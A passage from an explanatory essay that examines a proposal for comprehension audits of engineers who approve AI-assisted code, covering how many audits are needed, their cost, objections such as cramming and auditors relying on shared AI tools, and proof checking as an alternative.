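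Suppose the program averages three scores, and every completed run averages 80. A run that stops early scored 90 for accuracy but has no result for the other two, including safety. If the program fills in the medians for those, 85 and 80, the run averages 85 and wins without taking the safety test. The leader does not know whether this has happened, so the team fails, even though colleagues reviewed every change.

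In the second example, an engineer repeats a test after a strange result, leaves the first result out of his report, and cannot justify doing so. He passes because he knows what he did and can discuss its weaknesses. Passing him is meant to keep lost understanding separate from bad judgement. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also means that a pass is not evidence of good work.

### How many audits are enough

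Auditors cannot examine everything, so they have to sample. If a share f of all contributions would fail an audit, n randomly chosen contributions all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Reaching a 99% chance takes 17 audits if f is 25%, and 90 if f is 5%.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% | Chance with 17 audits |
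|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 99% |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 | 83% |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 | 58% |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 | 16% |

Seventeen audits a quarter would therefore probably reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but could easily miss a single dangerous contribution that nobody understands. Even 17 passes in a row would be weak reassurance, because that would happen about one time in twenty if 16% of contributions deserved to fail. Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors look for warning signs when failures are rare.

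The formula also assumes that the auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognise only 60% of them, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%, and they need 29 audits instead of 17.

### Objections to the audits

The audits themselves seem to require only a modest amount of time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours (roughly 45 per audit), and company staff about 150 hours, not counting time to train the auditors and arrange their access. The estimate also leaves out the time engineers would spend understanding work they now only skim, which would probably be the largest demand. If the audits succeeded, they would slow the company down, and competitors without audits would gain. Bodkin and colleagues accept that this pressure may lead companies to weaken the audits, and consider a legal mandate the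 strongest remedy.

Engineers might also study the code just before the meeting. Short notice limits this, and follow-up questions make a memorised answer less useful, as they did with the team leader in the example. Under the proposal, companies would also protect individuals from punishment for a failed audit, but a team whose release is at stake would still have a strong reason to cram. An engineer who has studied the code for two days does understand it better, so the main harm of cramming would be that the audit statistics overstate how well people understood the work when they approved it.

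The auditors face the same volume of code as the engineers, so they will need AI tools to prepare. The proposal allows this if they run the meeting and grade it from their own understanding, and a review board would look for auditors who rely too much on AI. This is the least convincing of the replies. Two people cannot read hundreds of code changes closely in 45 hours, so they will often look only at the parts an AI tool selects. If the auditors and the engineers use the same model, both may overlook the same fault. The pilot would require two auditors to agree on at least 90% of their ratings, but they could agree because the same tool misled them both.

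Bodkin and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody needs to understand code that meets a checked specification. They argue that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone proves that such review is adequate, and that people must also understand the code of the systems that control AI. This is a reason not to rely on AI reviewers, but it does not answer Kleppmann, who would rely on a proof checker. A checked proof is better evidence that code has the proved property than an engineer's explanation is.

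Auditors could accommodate his view by changing their questions. If a proof covers a component, they could ask what the specification leaves out, which inputs it excludes and who tests its assumptions. Those questions would have exposed the gap in Succinct's theorem about the JALR instruction. Lin and colleagues' minimum for software centres on assumptions, invariants and failures, which is close to what someone needs to know to judge a specification.

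People who decide what to build next may need to know more than the specification. Willison describes a talk in which Geoffrey Litt argued that developers must understand code well enough to keep taking part in the work with the model. An engineer who has lost track of how a program works can reject a bad result but will struggle to suggest a better design.

No company appears to have tried comprehension audits, and the proposal lists the lack of real-world experience as a limitation. The proposed pilot would measure cost and agreement between auditors, but if it found no gaps in understanding, nobody could tell whether there were none or the auditors had missed them. The company could check by secretly sending a few engineers to answer questions about a contribution they had never worked on. If the auditors passed them too, the audit would not be measuring understanding.
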